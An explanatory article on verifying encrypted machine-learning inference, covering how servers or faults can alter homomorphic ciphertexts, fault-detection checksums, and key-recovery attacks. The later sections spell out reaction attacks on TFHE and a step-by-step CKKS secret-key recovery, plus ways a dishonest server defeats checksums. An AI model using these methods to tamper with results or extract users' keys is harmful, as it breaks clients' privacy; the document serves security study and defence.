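# Checking that encrypted machine-learning results were not tampered with

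## How encrypted inference works and why its results can be changed unseen

Homomorphic encryption lets someone without the secret key compute on encrypted data. The result is also encrypted data, or ciphertext, which only the key holder can read. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows any computation. In private machine-learning inference, for example, a hospital encrypts a patient's record, a company runs its diagnostic model on the ciphertext, and the hospital decrypts the prediction. The company learns neither the record nor the prediction, and it doesn't have to hand over its model.

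The client holds the private input and the secret key, and the server does the computation. The model owner may be the server or another company that rents the server's machines.

Encryption stops the server from reading the input but does not ensure that the server runs the right computation. The server could run a smaller model to save money, or shift the answer by an amount it chooses, and the result would still decrypt normally. This is possible because homomorphic encryption is malleable, meaning that anyone can turn a ciphertext into a valid ciphertext of a related message without the key. Without malleability, the server could not compute on encrypted data at all. Verifiable homomorphic encryption adds a check that the client uses to accept or reject the result.

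### One request from start to finish

A convenient example is a tiny credit-card fraud detector, a neural network with three layers of 128, 64 and 2 units. Kun (2026), a Google engineer, timed it with HEIR, Google's open-source compiler for turning trained models into programs that run on encrypted inputs.

Before the first request, the client generates a secret key, which it keeps, and public evaluation keys, which it uploads once. The server needs the evaluation keys to multiply and rearrange encrypted numbers. For each card transaction, the client packs the 82 numbers that describe it into a single ciphertext, which can hold a long vector of numbers. Each position in the vector is called a slot. Encrypting took 19 milliseconds.

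The server holds the model's weights unencrypted but handles the client's data only as ciphertexts. It multiplies the encrypted numbers by the first layer's weights, applies the activation function, and moves on to the next layer. This took about two seconds on one processor thread, roughly 4,000 times as long as the 0.5 milliseconds the same model needs on unencrypted data. The client decrypted the answer in half a millisecond and read two scores, 16.46 for "legitimate" and −16.78 for "fraud", so the model had classified the transaction as legitimate.

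In CKKS, the encryption scheme behind most encrypted machine learning, a server can add two vectors slot by slot, multiply them slot by slot, or rotate a vector so that its entries move to other slots. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) lists only these three operations. Matrix products can be built from them, but a sigmoid or softmax cannot, so the server uses a polynomial that approximates it over the range of inputs it expects. The encrypted network therefore computes a slightly different function from the original even without tampering.

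Wide input ranges require polynomials of higher degree, and language models produce very wide ranges. To run the language model Llama-2-7B under encryption, Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, first had to reduce the range of its activations. They put a few special tokens in front of every input and rotated the model's internal coordinates so that no single coordinate became very large. This reduced the relevant range from about 2,400 to 6. Lim and colleagues note that in existing designs the client must split the text into tokens and turn these into vectors before encrypting.

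### Inside a ciphertext

A cipher small enough to work by hand has the same basic structure as the real ones. All arithmetic is modulo 1024, so numbers wrap round to 0 when they reach 1024. The secret key is the pair (3, 5). To encrypt the message 2, the client picks a random mask, say (100, 200), and multiplies it by the key, which gives 100·3 + 200·5 = 1300 and wraps round to 276. The client then multiplies the message by a fixed scale of 64, which gives 128, and adds a small random error, here 3. The ciphertext consists of the unencrypted mask and the number 276 + 128 + 3 = 407.

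To decrypt, the client recomputes 276 from the mask and the key and subtracts it from 407. This leaves 131, which rounds to 2 when divided by 64. Somebody without the key sees the mask and 407 but cannot work out the 276. The error prevents an eavesdropper who knows a few messages from finding the key by solving ordinary linear equations. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the key when the error is present and the numbers are far larger. In practice, polynomials replace the short lists. Park and colleagues give 65,536 coefficients as the typical size, enough for 32,768 slots of complex numbers in ordinary CKKS.

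Cryptographers call the error noise, and it grows with computation. If the server triples everything in the ciphertext, the client decrypts it to 393, which is 6·64 + 9. The message, 6, is correct, and the error has tripled to 9. Rounding removes any error below 32, half the scale. If the server multiplies by eleven instead, the error reaches 33. There is room for only 1024/64 = 16 different messages, so the correct answer, 22, wraps round to 6. The error is now too large for rounding to remove, so the client reads 7 even though nobody cheated.

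Multiplying two ciphertexts by each other is harder on the noise. Kun (2026), in *CKKS — Addition and Multiplication*, works through the algebra. Write a ciphertext as a pair (c₀, c₁) for which c₀ + c₁s = m + e, where s is the secret key, m the scaled message and e the error. Take a second pair (d₀, d₁) with message m′ and error e′. Adding the pairs part by part gives a ciphertext of m + m′ with error e + e′. For a product, the server has to multiply out (c₀ + c₁s)(d₀ + d₁s), which comes to

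c₀d₀ + (c₀d₁ + c₁d₀)s + c₁d₁s² = mm′ + (me′ + em′ + ee′).

The error now depends on the messages as well as the old errors. The scale is squared because each message carried one factor of it. The ciphertext has three parts because decryption involves s² as well as s.

Ciphertext maintenance deals with all this. These are operations that leave the message alone, up to small errors, and keep the ciphertext usable:

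- **Relinearisation** folds the third part back into the first two. For this the server needs an evaluation key that contains s² in encrypted form. Rotations need evaluation keys too, one for each distance by which the server wants to rotate.
- **Rescaling**, a form of modulus switching, divides by the scale once to undo the squaring. It also shrinks the modulus by the same factor, so a ciphertext survives only a fixed number of multiplications, its levels.
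- **Bootstrapping** makes room for further computation once the levels have run out. In most schemes it lowers the noise directly; in CKKS it restores the modulus. Lim and colleagues describe it as frequently the main bottleneck in language models.

Kun puts the evaluation keys for all this at about 40 GiB per user for the largest HEIR examples, mostly because of bootstrapping. A proof that the server handled the ciphertexts correctly also has to cover maintenance, which makes up much of the server's work and involves rounding and changes of modulus as well as plain arithmetic.

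### The main schemes

Most work in the field uses four schemes. Two of them, BFV and BGV, compute on integers and give the client the exact answer as long as the noise stays within bounds. BFV keeps the message in the high digits and the noise in the low ones, as the toy cipher does, and BGV does the reverse.

CKKS computes on approximate real or complex numbers. It does not cleanly separate the message from the noise, so the error ends up in the last digits of the answer, much like rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic. Neural networks tolerate this error well. In the fraud detector, encryption reduced precision by about two bits, and Park and colleagues found in simulation that Llama-2-7B predicted text no worse with twelve bits than with its usual number format. But the error makes results harder to check, because two untampered runs on fresh encryptions of the same input differ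 slightly in their last digits. The client therefore has to accept a small range of values as correct and decide how much deviation to allow.

TFHE works on small messages and is good at lookup tables. The server can apply any function of one variable during bootstrapping, according to a seminar notice in the *Events* of COSIC, a cryptography group at KU Leuven. It can therefore look up an activation function's value under encryption instead of approximating the function with a polynomial. HEIR supports all four schemes and lists TFHE as CGGI, after its inventors' initials.

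### Changing the answer without the key

The server can alter the earlier toy ciphertext, which has the mask (100, 200) and the number 407, so that the client reads a number that is 5 too high. It does not need to know the key, the message or the error, only the scale, which is public. It computes 5·64 = 320, adds that to 407, and sends back 727 with the same mask. The client subtracts 276 as usual and gets 451, which is 7·64 + 3, so it reads 7 instead of 2.

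The error is still 3, so a client that inspected the noise would see no change. The server could also ignore the client's ciphertext and return the mask (0, 0) with the number 450, which decrypts to 7 with an error of 2. The zeros would look odd, but a server with a public encryption key can disguise them with fresh randomness.

The server can reverse the fraud detector's decision without choosing an amount, by multiplying the returned ciphertext by −1. The client then decrypts −16.46 for "legitimate" and 16.78 for "fraud", and blocks an honest customer's card. The server doesn't need to learn either score, because negating both always reverses their order.

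A rule about ciphertexts can't exclude such changes, because an honest server may perform the same operations. It adds a constant when it adds a layer's bias, and it may multiply by −1 because the model contains that weight. The tampered ciphertext is therefore valid, but the server used the wrong operations to produce it, and the client did not see which operations the server used.

Most work on FHE avoids the problem by assuming an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it processes (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, 2023). Viand and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable in some settings, such as between institutions that trust each other and use encryption to comply with regulations. But an outsider can break into a trusted institution's server too. Although Lim and colleagues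 write that FHE gives strong privacy without requiring trust in the server, their claim depends on the same assumption, because the client still trusts the server to run the right computation.

### Three tools for checking

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that a sender computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the same key can check whether the message still matches its tag. An ordinary tag fails after any change at all, honest computation included, so FHE needs homomorphic tags, which the server can combine into a valid tag for the result. The crudest version multiplies each message m by a secret number k. The tags of two messages then add up to the tag of their sum. A server that wants to slip in an extra 5 would have to add 5k to the tag, and it does not know k. (The tag needs encrypting as well, since anybody who knew one message and its tag could divide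 and find k.)

A server can use a succinct proof, or SNARK, to show that a given output ciphertext results from applying a given program to a given input ciphertext. The proof is short, and checking it should take much less computation than repeating the original work. A zero-knowledge SNARK reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so a model owner could prove that the server used a particular set of weights without showing them to the client. The server has to generate the proof, and Viand and colleagues warn that the overhead of proving FHE operations in a straightforward way is prohibitive, because general-purpose proof systems have to emulate the polynomial arithmetic inside the ciphertexts.

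Attestation relies on hardware. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called an enclave, that even the machine's operating system cannot tamper with, and then sign a statement about which program ran there. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat system built this way. The client sends encrypted prompts only after the enclave proves that it is a genuine Nvidia H100 graphics processor in confidential mode. For a large enough model and long inputs, the protection added less than 1% to the response time. The prompts are decrypted inside the enclave, so the hardware must also keep them secret. If the enclave ran FHE instead, the hardware would only need to guarantee that the right program ran. In both cases, the client has to trust the manufacturer.

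### Encrypted inference in late 2026

Encrypted inference now works for models that were out of reach a few years ago, but it is very slow. In January 2026, Pindado, Spendlhofer and colleagues (2026) still judged in *SoK of Private Deep Neural Network Inference with Approximate Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that time and memory limited the technique to "severely reduced models and datasets". ("SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge, a kind of survey.) A few months later, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) counted in *SoK* 20 CKKS systems that run language models of up to 8 billion parameters from end to end. Only a fifth of these systems run a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted. They estimate that encrypted inference is roughly 10,000 times slower than unencrypted inference.

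Google's aims are less ambitious. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026), published in August, presents four applications of HEIR: the fraud detector, a network intrusion detector, a content recommender and a detector of spoken trigger words. In the more candid companion post that gives the fraud detector's timings, Kun reports that the intrusion detector takes 30 seconds, the recommender five minutes and the trigger-word detector 20 minutes, each on one processor thread. The recommender takes about half a second on a graphics processor. Kun recommends the technology when both the data and the model are sensitive, the model is modest, there are few simultaneous users and the server does not need to see the result.

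The most ambitious public system is Bel-0, which the start-up Belfort released on November 30, 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model, on eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) gives its speed as about two tokens (word fragments) per second, and Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a more exact 1.7. Bel-0 accepts prompts of at most 128 tokens, and prompt and answer together cannot exceed 513. In January Park and colleagues needed 33 seconds per token, though on much cheaper hardware and with a context of up to 4,096 tokens, of which only the last 128 were encrypted.

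De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, also writes that only the user holds the key that decrypts the answer, but all users of the public preview share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it. Anyone who obtains a preview ciphertext can therefore decrypt it, including whoever runs the server, even if no copy of the key is stored there. Belfort discloses this on its limitations page and tells people to use only test data. It says it chose a shared key because each secret key requires about 45 GB of evaluation keys. Testers have already run the system with their own keys, and Belfort says future releases will generate each user's key on the user's device.

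Other ways of keeping prompts private are closer to practical use than FHE. Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, consider attested hardware usable at scale today and treat FHE as the long-term goal. Yaluhin (2026), in *SoK*, scored five families of techniques on performance, utility and fit to the threat, and found none that did well on all three. Both papers focus on who can read the data. Andreoletti and colleagues, for example, define privacy as only the client being able to read the prompt and the completion, so a server that returned encrypted nonsense would satisfy their definition.

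HEIR's announcement also promises privacy but not correct results. In the companion post, Kun discusses cheating by the client. A user who decrypts the result of a fingerprint check could lie about it to the server, so the user would need to supply a zero-knowledge proof. Under the heading "No proof of correct computation", Belfort states that a dishonest server could run a different model and return the output as a valid encryption. It adds that conventional cloud AI services offer no such proof either.

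That reply is fair for ordinary services, though those that run models in attested hardware can at least give the client evidence of which program ran. The comparison holds less well for privacy. A conventional provider can already read the prompt, so tampering gains it no access to the data. Under homomorphic encryption, tampering can give the server access, because, as Viand and colleagues point out, it may recover the secret key by watching how the client reacts to altered ciphertexts.

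## Who or what can alter an encrypted result

A wrong prediction can come from an outsider on the network, a company relaying the traffic, the server or a faulty chip. The client usually can't tell these apart, because each leaves a ciphertext that still decrypts to some number. But a measure that stops one may not stop another.

### Outsiders and relays

Someone who can rewrite the traffic between client and server can make any change that needs no key, such as shifting the fraud detector's scores or reversing them. TLS, the standard protocol for securing web connections, prevents this by attaching a message authentication code to each piece of data, computed with a key that only the two ends of the connection know. An ordinary, non-homomorphic code is suitable here because nobody should be computing on a ciphertext in transit.

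A digital signature also protects a result after it leaves the connection. Anyone can use a public key to check that the holder of the matching private key signed those bytes. The signature has to cover the request too, or an outsider could answer a new request with an old signed result.

Signing results and sending them over a secure connection do not stop the server from altering them. The server holds the signing key and one end of the connection, so it can sign a ciphertext with reversed scores as easily as a correct one. The client learns who sent the result, which may help in a later dispute, but not how the sender computed it.

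Many online services put another company between the client and the model owner, for instance to filter or distribute requests. The client's TLS connection often ends at this relay, and a second one runs from there to the model owner. The relay can't read the FHE ciphertexts it passes between the two connections, but it can alter them, and both connections will still pass their checks. The client therefore has to count the relay as part of the server, unless the model owner computes on its own machines and signs the results there. In that case the client can check the signature, and the relay is no more dangerous than any other outsider.

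A server's signature doesn't reveal tampering when a cloud host runs the computation, because the host controls the memory that holds the ciphertexts and the weights. The result can also be altered when the host is honest. *DataSeal* (Santriaji, Xue and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who takes over the operating system or the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers. It also mentions RowHammer, an attack in which a program accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. All these changes happen before the server signs, so the signature covers the altered result.

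### A server with a motive

Besides running a smaller model, a server operator could save money by dropping a layer or using a polynomial that takes less computation for the activation function. The operator could also skip the fraud detector and return a fresh encryption of typical scores for "legitimate". If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, that answer is right 99.9% of the time. The client would notice a problem only as missed frauds accumulated, and tampering would be hard to recognize even then because a correctly run detector also misses some frauds.

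Besides reversing every score, a server can make the error depend on data it cannot read, because it can compute anything on the encrypted record. Suppose one of the 82 numbers in the record identifies the merchant. The server could add a few operations that raise the "legitimate" score whenever that number has a certain value. One shop's fraudulent payments would then go through while every other transaction got its correct score, and test transactions from other shops would not reveal the tampering. The server's operator would not be able to see which payments had triggered the rule.

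Research on integrity has often assumed that the client supplies both the data and the function. Viand and colleagues object that in machine-learning services the server usually chooses the function and adds its own inputs, the model's weights. Authentication codes don't work well when the server adds inputs, because only the client can create a tag for fresh data. According to the April 2026 survey *Systematic Review on Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, verifying that the inputs are correct or that the intended algorithm ran is still an open challenge.

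### What the client can see

The fraud detector's two scores would look just as plausible with their signs reversed, and the client cannot tell which pair is right because it relies on the service for the answer. If the client's software shows only the label, the client has even less to check, because both labels are valid answers. The software may also hide gross errors, since it would pick the larger of two scores even if they were 10³⁵ and −10³⁵.

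An output rule, such as rejecting scores outside the range from −40 to 40, would catch that kind of garbage if the software applied it before choosing a label, but it would miss a cheat who stays inside the range. A tight rule also rejects correct answers. Rajagede and Solihin (2025), in *Reliability Analysis of Fully Homomorphic Encryption Systems Under Memory Faults*, took 50 sample outputs and rejected any later output more than one standard deviation from the sample average. This worked well against random faults and added less than 1% to the running time, but they warn of false alarms. If correct outputs follow a bell curve, the rule would reject about a third of them.

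If the server can see which results the client rejects, the client also runs the risk of key recovery.

### How one flipped bit ruins a ciphertext

Faulty hardware can accidentally alter a result by flipping a bit in memory or during a calculation. If the program keeps running and returns a wrong result without warning, engineers call it silent data corruption. In an ordinary program, somebody may notice the error because it produces an impossible value. The operator of an FHE server can't spot errors this way, because ciphertexts look random whether or not they are damaged.

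Faults are also more likely under FHE, because it uses more memory and runs for longer. Rajagede and Solihin estimate that a memory fault is 100 million to a billion times as likely as in the same computation on unencrypted data. They assume a ciphertext of 262,144 bytes that carries a single byte of data. A ciphertext of that size can hold thousands of values, so the ratio is far smaller for a program that packs many values into each one.

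Flipping one random bit in the stored data before a single addition, multiplication or rotation made the result wrong every time in 10,000 trials. The trials tested CKKS and BGV in OpenFHE, a widely used open-source library. In CKKS, with inputs between 0 and 1, the typical error was around 10⁴ after a multiplication and up to 10¹⁹ after an addition. With parameters that allow five successive multiplications instead of one, it reached 10⁷⁹. BGV's errors were smaller because its decrypted numbers cannot exceed a fixed modulus, here 65,537.

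Rajagede and Solihin ran two CKKS models, a linear regression that predicts California house prices and a small neural network that sorts CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes. They flipped bits at 15 places, including the client's input before encryption, the weights and the intermediate results. The unencrypted network kept about 90% accuracy after one flip and nearly 80% after a burst of three. The encrypted network fell to about 10% after one flip, no better than guessing, wherever the flip occurred. The typical error in the predicted house prices rose from tens of thousands of dollars to nearly a trillion.

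Much of this damage comes from two standard speed-ups. One is the residue number system, which stores a large number as its remainders after division by several smaller ones. With 3 and 5, for example, the number 7 becomes the pair (1, 2). If a fault turns the 1 into a 0, the pair becomes (0, 2), which stands for 12, so a change of 1 in a remainder changes the number by 5. With the divisors used in practice, the change can be enormous.

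The other is the number theoretic transform (NTT), a relative of the Fourier transform that speeds up polynomial multiplication. Each output number is a weighted sum of all the input numbers. A four-number version with arithmetic modulo 5 turns (3, 1, 0, 2) into (1, 1, 0, 0). If a flipped bit changes the input to (3, 0, 0, 2), the output is (0, 4, 1, 2), and every entry is wrong. Rajagede and Solihin found the same effect at full size, where a single flip before the transform left errors in 100% of the polynomial's coefficients.

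*On the Sensitivity to Errors in Homomorphic Computing* (Mazzanti, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found that without these speed-ups, some bit flips in CKKS have no visible effect, for instance those too small to matter after the client divides by the scale. With the NTT switched on, any single flip ruined the result. Bit flips on the client's own machine can also do damage. In *Characterizing the Sensitivity to Individual Bit Flips in Client-Side Operations*, Mazzanti, Vega and colleagues (2025) flipped one bit while the client was preparing an image of a handwritten digit for encryption, and the image came back unrecognisable.

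Even without the speed-ups, it matters when the fault strikes. Chan, Mazzanti and colleagues (2026), in *When and Where Faults Matter*, analysed the multiplication of two ciphertexts (c₀, c₁) and (d₀, d₁), which uses c₀ twice. Suppose a fault adds f to c₀ before either use. Decryption then gives

(c₀ + f + c₁s)(d₀ + d₁s) = (c₀ + c₁s)(d₀ + d₁s) + f(m′ + e′),

where s is the secret key and m′ + e′ is the second message with its noise. The client gets the correct product plus the fault times the other message, so a small f does little harm. If the fault strikes between the two uses and corrupts only the product c₀d₁, the extra term is f·d₁·s. Nothing cancels the random-looking d₁, and the result is garbage.

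### How often a fault stays silent

In *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (March 2026), Mu, Yu and colleagues studied faults in the processor rather than in memory. They tested five basic CKKS operations in OpenFHE: addition and multiplication, each with either an encrypted or an unencrypted second operand, and rotation. They ran each program 10,000 times, flipping one random bit in the instruction stream per run, then decrypted the result without further faults. About 22% of the flips silently corrupted the result, and the rest crashed the program or did no harm.

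This is much lower than the 100% that Rajagede and Solihin found, but the two figures measure different things because they damaged the data itself. Many of a processor's instructions only track memory addresses or count loops, and a flip in one of these is more likely to stop the program than to change a ciphertext unnoticed.

Corrupted results were usually badly wrong in every slot. The largest errors grew from about 10³⁵ to 10¹²⁵ as the ciphertext modulus increased from 180 to 480 bits. Each additional 100 bits raised the largest error by a factor of about 10³⁰, or roughly 2¹⁰⁰, because a random error can land anywhere in the range the modulus allows. Mu and colleagues also injected faults into each of the seven steps of key switching, the procedure behind relinearisation and rotation. Every step had a silent corruption rate above 20%, so protecting only one would leave the others vulnerable.

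None of these experiments measures how often real machines fail. In a July follow-up, *An Efficient Fault-Tolerance Scheme for CKKS Computation on CPUs*, Mu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran four encrypted neural networks at different fault rates. The two smaller ones began to lose accuracy at around one fault per 100 million to one billion instructions. A processor core executes billions of instructions per second, so that rate is at least one fault every second or so, far more than occur in a working computer. A single prediction is therefore unlikely to go wrong this way. A large service that runs for months is more exposed, and the March study cites reports of silent corruption in production at Meta, Google and Alibaba.

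### Protection against random faults

Of the thorough protections, a checksum carried through the computation with the data adds the least overhead. Santriaji and colleagues illustrate this with a small matrix product. A matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 5) gets a third row, (4, 6), which is the sum of the other two. Multiplying it by a matrix with rows (8, 3) and (7, 2) gives rows (31, 11), (43, 13) and (74, 24). The last row is again the sum of the first two, and an error in one entry would break this relation. The NTT is also a matrix multiplication, so a similar check works for it.

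| Study | Protection | Effect | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajagede and Solihin | Error-correcting code, in software | Corrects single flips; detects 6% of three-bit bursts | 90.1% time, 12.5% memory |
| Rajagede and Solihin | Three copies and a majority vote | Detects all faults tested | Over 200% time and memory |
| Rajagede and Solihin | Checksum on stored data only | Detects 40.3% | 18.8% time |
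| Rajagede and Solihin | Test that each number is below its modulus | Detects 11.2% | 1.5% time |
| Mu and colleagues, March | Running each step twice | Cuts silent corruption from 20–22% to under 0.1% | About 100% time |
| Mu and colleagues, March | Checksum on each step | Cuts it to under 0.1% | 13–16% time |
| Mu and colleagues, July | Checksums built into the steps | Detects all 150,000 corrupted results | 6.8% time on average |

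Rajagede and Solihin's checksum compares stored data with a value recorded earlier, so it misses errors that arise during the computation. The checksums in the March study test each step's output against its input.

The July version has less overhead because the program adds up the checksum while it is already using the numbers, and because neighbouring steps share a check. A more basic scheme that the group tried for comparison had an overhead of 33.4%. When a check fails, the server repeats only the affected step or pair of steps, which takes less than 1% of the total running time.

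The client can run its own test when the data are real numbers, because the imaginary parts of the CKKS slots should then contain only noise. OpenFHE can estimate the noise from these parts during decryption and warn the client if the noise is too large. Rajagede and Solihin found this test about as effective as their output rule, with similarly little extra computation. But both tests run after the server has finished, so if either fails, the server has to repeat the whole computation.

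### Fault checks and deliberate cheating

The matrix example also shows how to cheat a checksum. Santriaji and colleagues change the 3 in the first row to 4 and make a matching change in the checksum row, from 4 to 5. The product's first row becomes (39, 14) and its last row (82, 27). Since 39 + 43 = 82 and 14 + 13 = 27, the wrong result passes. A random fault is very unlikely to make two matching changes, but anyone who knows the rule can easily make them. The July study acknowledges that specially structured errors can escape its checksums too, and its 100% detection rate applies to single random flips. OpenFHE's noise test has a similar gap, because a server can add a constant to the real part of a slot without changing the imaginary part.

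A dishonest server can get past the checks in the table without making matching changes, because it runs them itself and can switch them off or ignore their results. A server that substitutes a smaller model can leave every check on, because the checks test whether each step was carried out correctly, not whether the step belongs to the promised model.

These checks are more useful when the server is honest and somebody else attacks its hardware. In *GlitchFHE*, Mankali, Nabeel and colleagues (2025) studied such attacks on specialised FHE chips, covering both CKKS and BFV and applications that included neural networks. They worked out when and where to disturb the computation so that a limited number of faults would have a controlled effect on the decrypted output. Checksums would force this attacker to coordinate several faults so that the sums still match.

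To detect tampering by the server as well, the client needs a check that the server can neither skip nor predict. Santriaji and colleagues compute the extra rows with a secret key and encrypt them, so a cheating server does not know how to change them to match an altered result. A check strong enough for deliberate tampering also catches random faults, but Rajagede and Solihin note that most methods of this kind make the computation at least ten times slower. They name *DataSeal* as an exception for large inputs, but it requires the client to know exactly what the server computes, which a company with a proprietary model may not want to reveal.

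## How tampered results can reveal the client's data

A server can sometimes work out the client's secret key by altering results and watching how the client reacts. It can then read every input encrypted under that key, including old ones it has kept.

This is possible because decryption combines the ciphertext with the key. In the toy cipher from the first section, the key is (3, 5), and the client decrypts by subtracting the mask times the key. In a correctly made ciphertext, this cancels the key's contribution. A server that makes up its own ciphertext can prevent the cancellation. Suppose it returns the mask (960, 0) with the number 0. Modulo 1024, 960 is the same as −64, so the client computes 0 + 64·3 = 192, divides by 64 and reads 3, the first number of the key.

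The server learns nothing from this unless the client sends the 3 back, which few clients would do. But much less is enough. Suppose the client expects one of four labels, numbered 0 to 3, and asks for a rerun if it reads anything else. The server takes an honest ciphertext of the message 2, with the mask (100, 200) and the number 407, and guesses that the key's first number is 4. It adds 256 to the first number of the mask and 4·256 to the 407. If the guess were right, the two changes would cancel. It is wrong by one, so the message shifts by 256/64 = 4, and the client reads 6 and asks for a rerun. Next the server tries 3. The changes cancel, the client reads 2 and carries on, and the server has found the first number of the key. (A guess of 7 would also have passed, because 4·256 wraps round to 0, but real keys usually contain only −1, 0 and 1.)

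The attack works only if the client decrypts whatever it receives, reacts differently to bad results, lets the server see the difference, and keeps using the same key. Cryptographers call a client that answers the server in this way an oracle. A decryption oracle returns the decrypted message, while a decryption-failure oracle, such as the client that requests a rerun, shows only whether a ciphertext decrypted properly.

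### What the security definitions cover

The usual definition of security for homomorphic encryption is IND-CPA (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack). The attacker gets the public keys, picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and has to say which one was encrypted. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than guessing. The attacker may compute anything from the ciphertext but never sees a decryption, whereas stricter definitions let it see some.

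| Definition | Decryptions the attacker can ask for | Current schemes |
|---|---|---|
| IND-CPA | None | BFV, BGV, CKKS and TFHE meet it |
| IND-CPA-D | Honestly computed results whose exact value the attacker already knows | Plain CKKS fails; the others fail if decryption errors are too frequent |
| IND-CCA1 | Any ciphertext, until the test ciphertext arrives | All four fail |
| IND-CCA2 | Any ciphertext except the test ciphertext, at any time | No homomorphic scheme can meet it |

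A scheme that allows additions on ciphertexts cannot be IND-CCA2 secure. *GKS Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) gives a one-line proof, which it presents as folklore. The attacker adds an encryption of zero to the test ciphertext. This produces a different ciphertext with the same message, so the attacker may ask for its decryption and learn the message.

IND-CCA1 is possible in principle, but in *Relations Among New CCA Security Notions for Approximate FHE*, Brzuska, Canard and colleagues call all four practical schemes "trivially CCA1 insecure". They study vCCA, a stronger definition that homomorphic schemes can still reach, which Manulis and Nguyen proposed in 2024, and extend it to approximate schemes such as CKKS. Under vCCA, every ciphertext has to carry a proof of how it was derived, and the attacker can't get decryptions of anything derived from the test ciphertext. Brzuska and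 colleagues doubt that the constructions will be efficient for arbitrary computations but are more hopeful about simple ones, such as averaging.

### From full decryptions to single failures

An attacker with a full decryption oracle can recover the secret key almost immediately. Viand and colleagues describe an attack by Chenal and Tang on BV, an early homomorphic scheme. The client decrypts a BV ciphertext (c₀, c₁) by computing c₀ + c₁s, where s is the secret key, so the pair (0, 1) decrypts to s.

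A client could easily recognise (0, 1) and refuse to decrypt it, but the evaluation keys it gave the server are harder to refuse. In BGV, the relinearisation key is a valid encryption of s², and nobody without the secret key can tell it from an ordinary ciphertext. If the server returned this key as a "result" and learned the decryption, it would have s². *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* (2019) describes an attack on BFV that gets the whole secret key from a single decryption.

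Few applications give out full decryptions, but Viand and colleagues argue that many reveal failures. Their example is the formula x·w₁ + w₂, which appears in almost every neural network. The client supplies the input x, and the server supplies the weights w₁ and the bias w₂. If the server sets w₁ to zero, the result is w₂ whatever the client sent, so the server can choose what the client will decrypt. The server has still evaluated the formula correctly, so a proof of correct evaluation would pass.

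The server can also cause a failure by supplying weights far larger than the client expects, which makes the noise overflow. Viand and colleagues point out that developers tune FHE applications for speed and leave little room for extra noise, so almost any outsized input will cause an overflow.

A failure is useful to the server because it depends on the error in the ciphertext, and the error is what protects the key. In the toy ciphertext, the error is 3, and rounding removes anything below 32. If the server adds 28 to the 407, the error becomes 31 and the client still reads 2. If it adds 29, the client reads 3. A server that can see where the failures begin knows that the original error was 3. If it also knows that the message is 2, it can subtract 128 and 3 from 407, which leaves

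100·s₁ + 200·s₂ = 276 (modulo 1024),

an ordinary linear equation in the two numbers of the key. With enough of these equations, it can solve for the key.

In *vr2FHE*, Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues used this method against TFHE and a related scheme, FHEW, finding each error by binary search. According to the survey *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), recovering a full key took 19,838 client queries for TFHE and 7,565 for FHEW.

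The second attack changes the mask instead. TFHE's keys consist of zeros and ones, so changing one number in the mask affects the result only if the matching key bit is 1. Each query therefore reveals one bit of the key. If the query causes no failure, the bit is 0, so almost half the key leaks while the client is reading correct results.

### The October 2026 attack on CKKS

These attacks depend on finding a sharp point at which decryption starts to fail, and CKKS doesn't have one because its errors only blur the last digits of the answer. In *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026) found an attack that works on CKKS anyway and needs only one accept-or-reject signal per query.

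A CKKS key is a polynomial with thousands of coefficients, usually each −1, 0 or 1. The guessing trick from the toy cipher would have to guess all of them at once, which is hopeless. Instead, the server uses an operation called coefficient-to-slot, a standard part of CKKS bootstrapping, to move each coefficient of an encrypted polynomial into its own slot. The attack runs as follows:

1. The server takes the client's public encryption key, a pair (a, b) with b = as + e, and subtracts the scale Δ from a. Decryption subtracts the first part times s from the second, so the new pair decrypts to b − (a − Δ)s = Δs + e. The server now has an encryption of the secret key.
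2. It applies coefficient-to-slot, which puts each coefficient of the key in a separate slot.
3. It multiplies one slot by 4 and all the others by 0, then adds a fresh encryption of zero so that no two queries look related.
4. The client decrypts this and checks that every slot lies between −1 and 1. A coefficient of 0 passes, while 1 or −1 produces 4 or −4 and fails.
5. For each coefficient that failed, the server sends another query with 4 subtracted from the slot. A coefficient of 1 now gives 0 and passes, and −1 gives −8 and fails.

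Bian and colleagues tested this attack on Lattigo, an open-source FHE library, with standard parameters. The attack recovered the complete key in all 160 runs with ordinary keys. A key with 4,096 coefficients took about 6,800 queries and 30 seconds, and one with 65,536 took about 109,000 queries and 142 minutes. These query counts are within about 5% of the theoretical minimum when each query returns one bit.

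Some systems use sparse keys, in which nearly all coefficients are zero, to reduce the computation needed for bootstrapping. This lets the server test many slots at once and keep halving any group that fails. It needed 338 queries for a 4,096-coefficient key with 32 non-zero coefficients, and 1,801 for a 65,536-coefficient key with 128. Once the server has located the non-zero coefficients, it can calculate their signs from the public key without more queries. Calculating the signs of 128 coefficients took 25 minutes.

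The client in these experiments was a test program that answered immediately, but a real attack could go only as fast as the client sent requests. At 1,000 requests a day, 109,000 queries would take more than three months, and 1,801 would take less than two days. Automatic retries would shorten both times.

The server also needs the rotation keys for coefficient-to-slot. Clients normally upload these keys for any program that bootstraps, including encrypted language models, but small programs may not need them.

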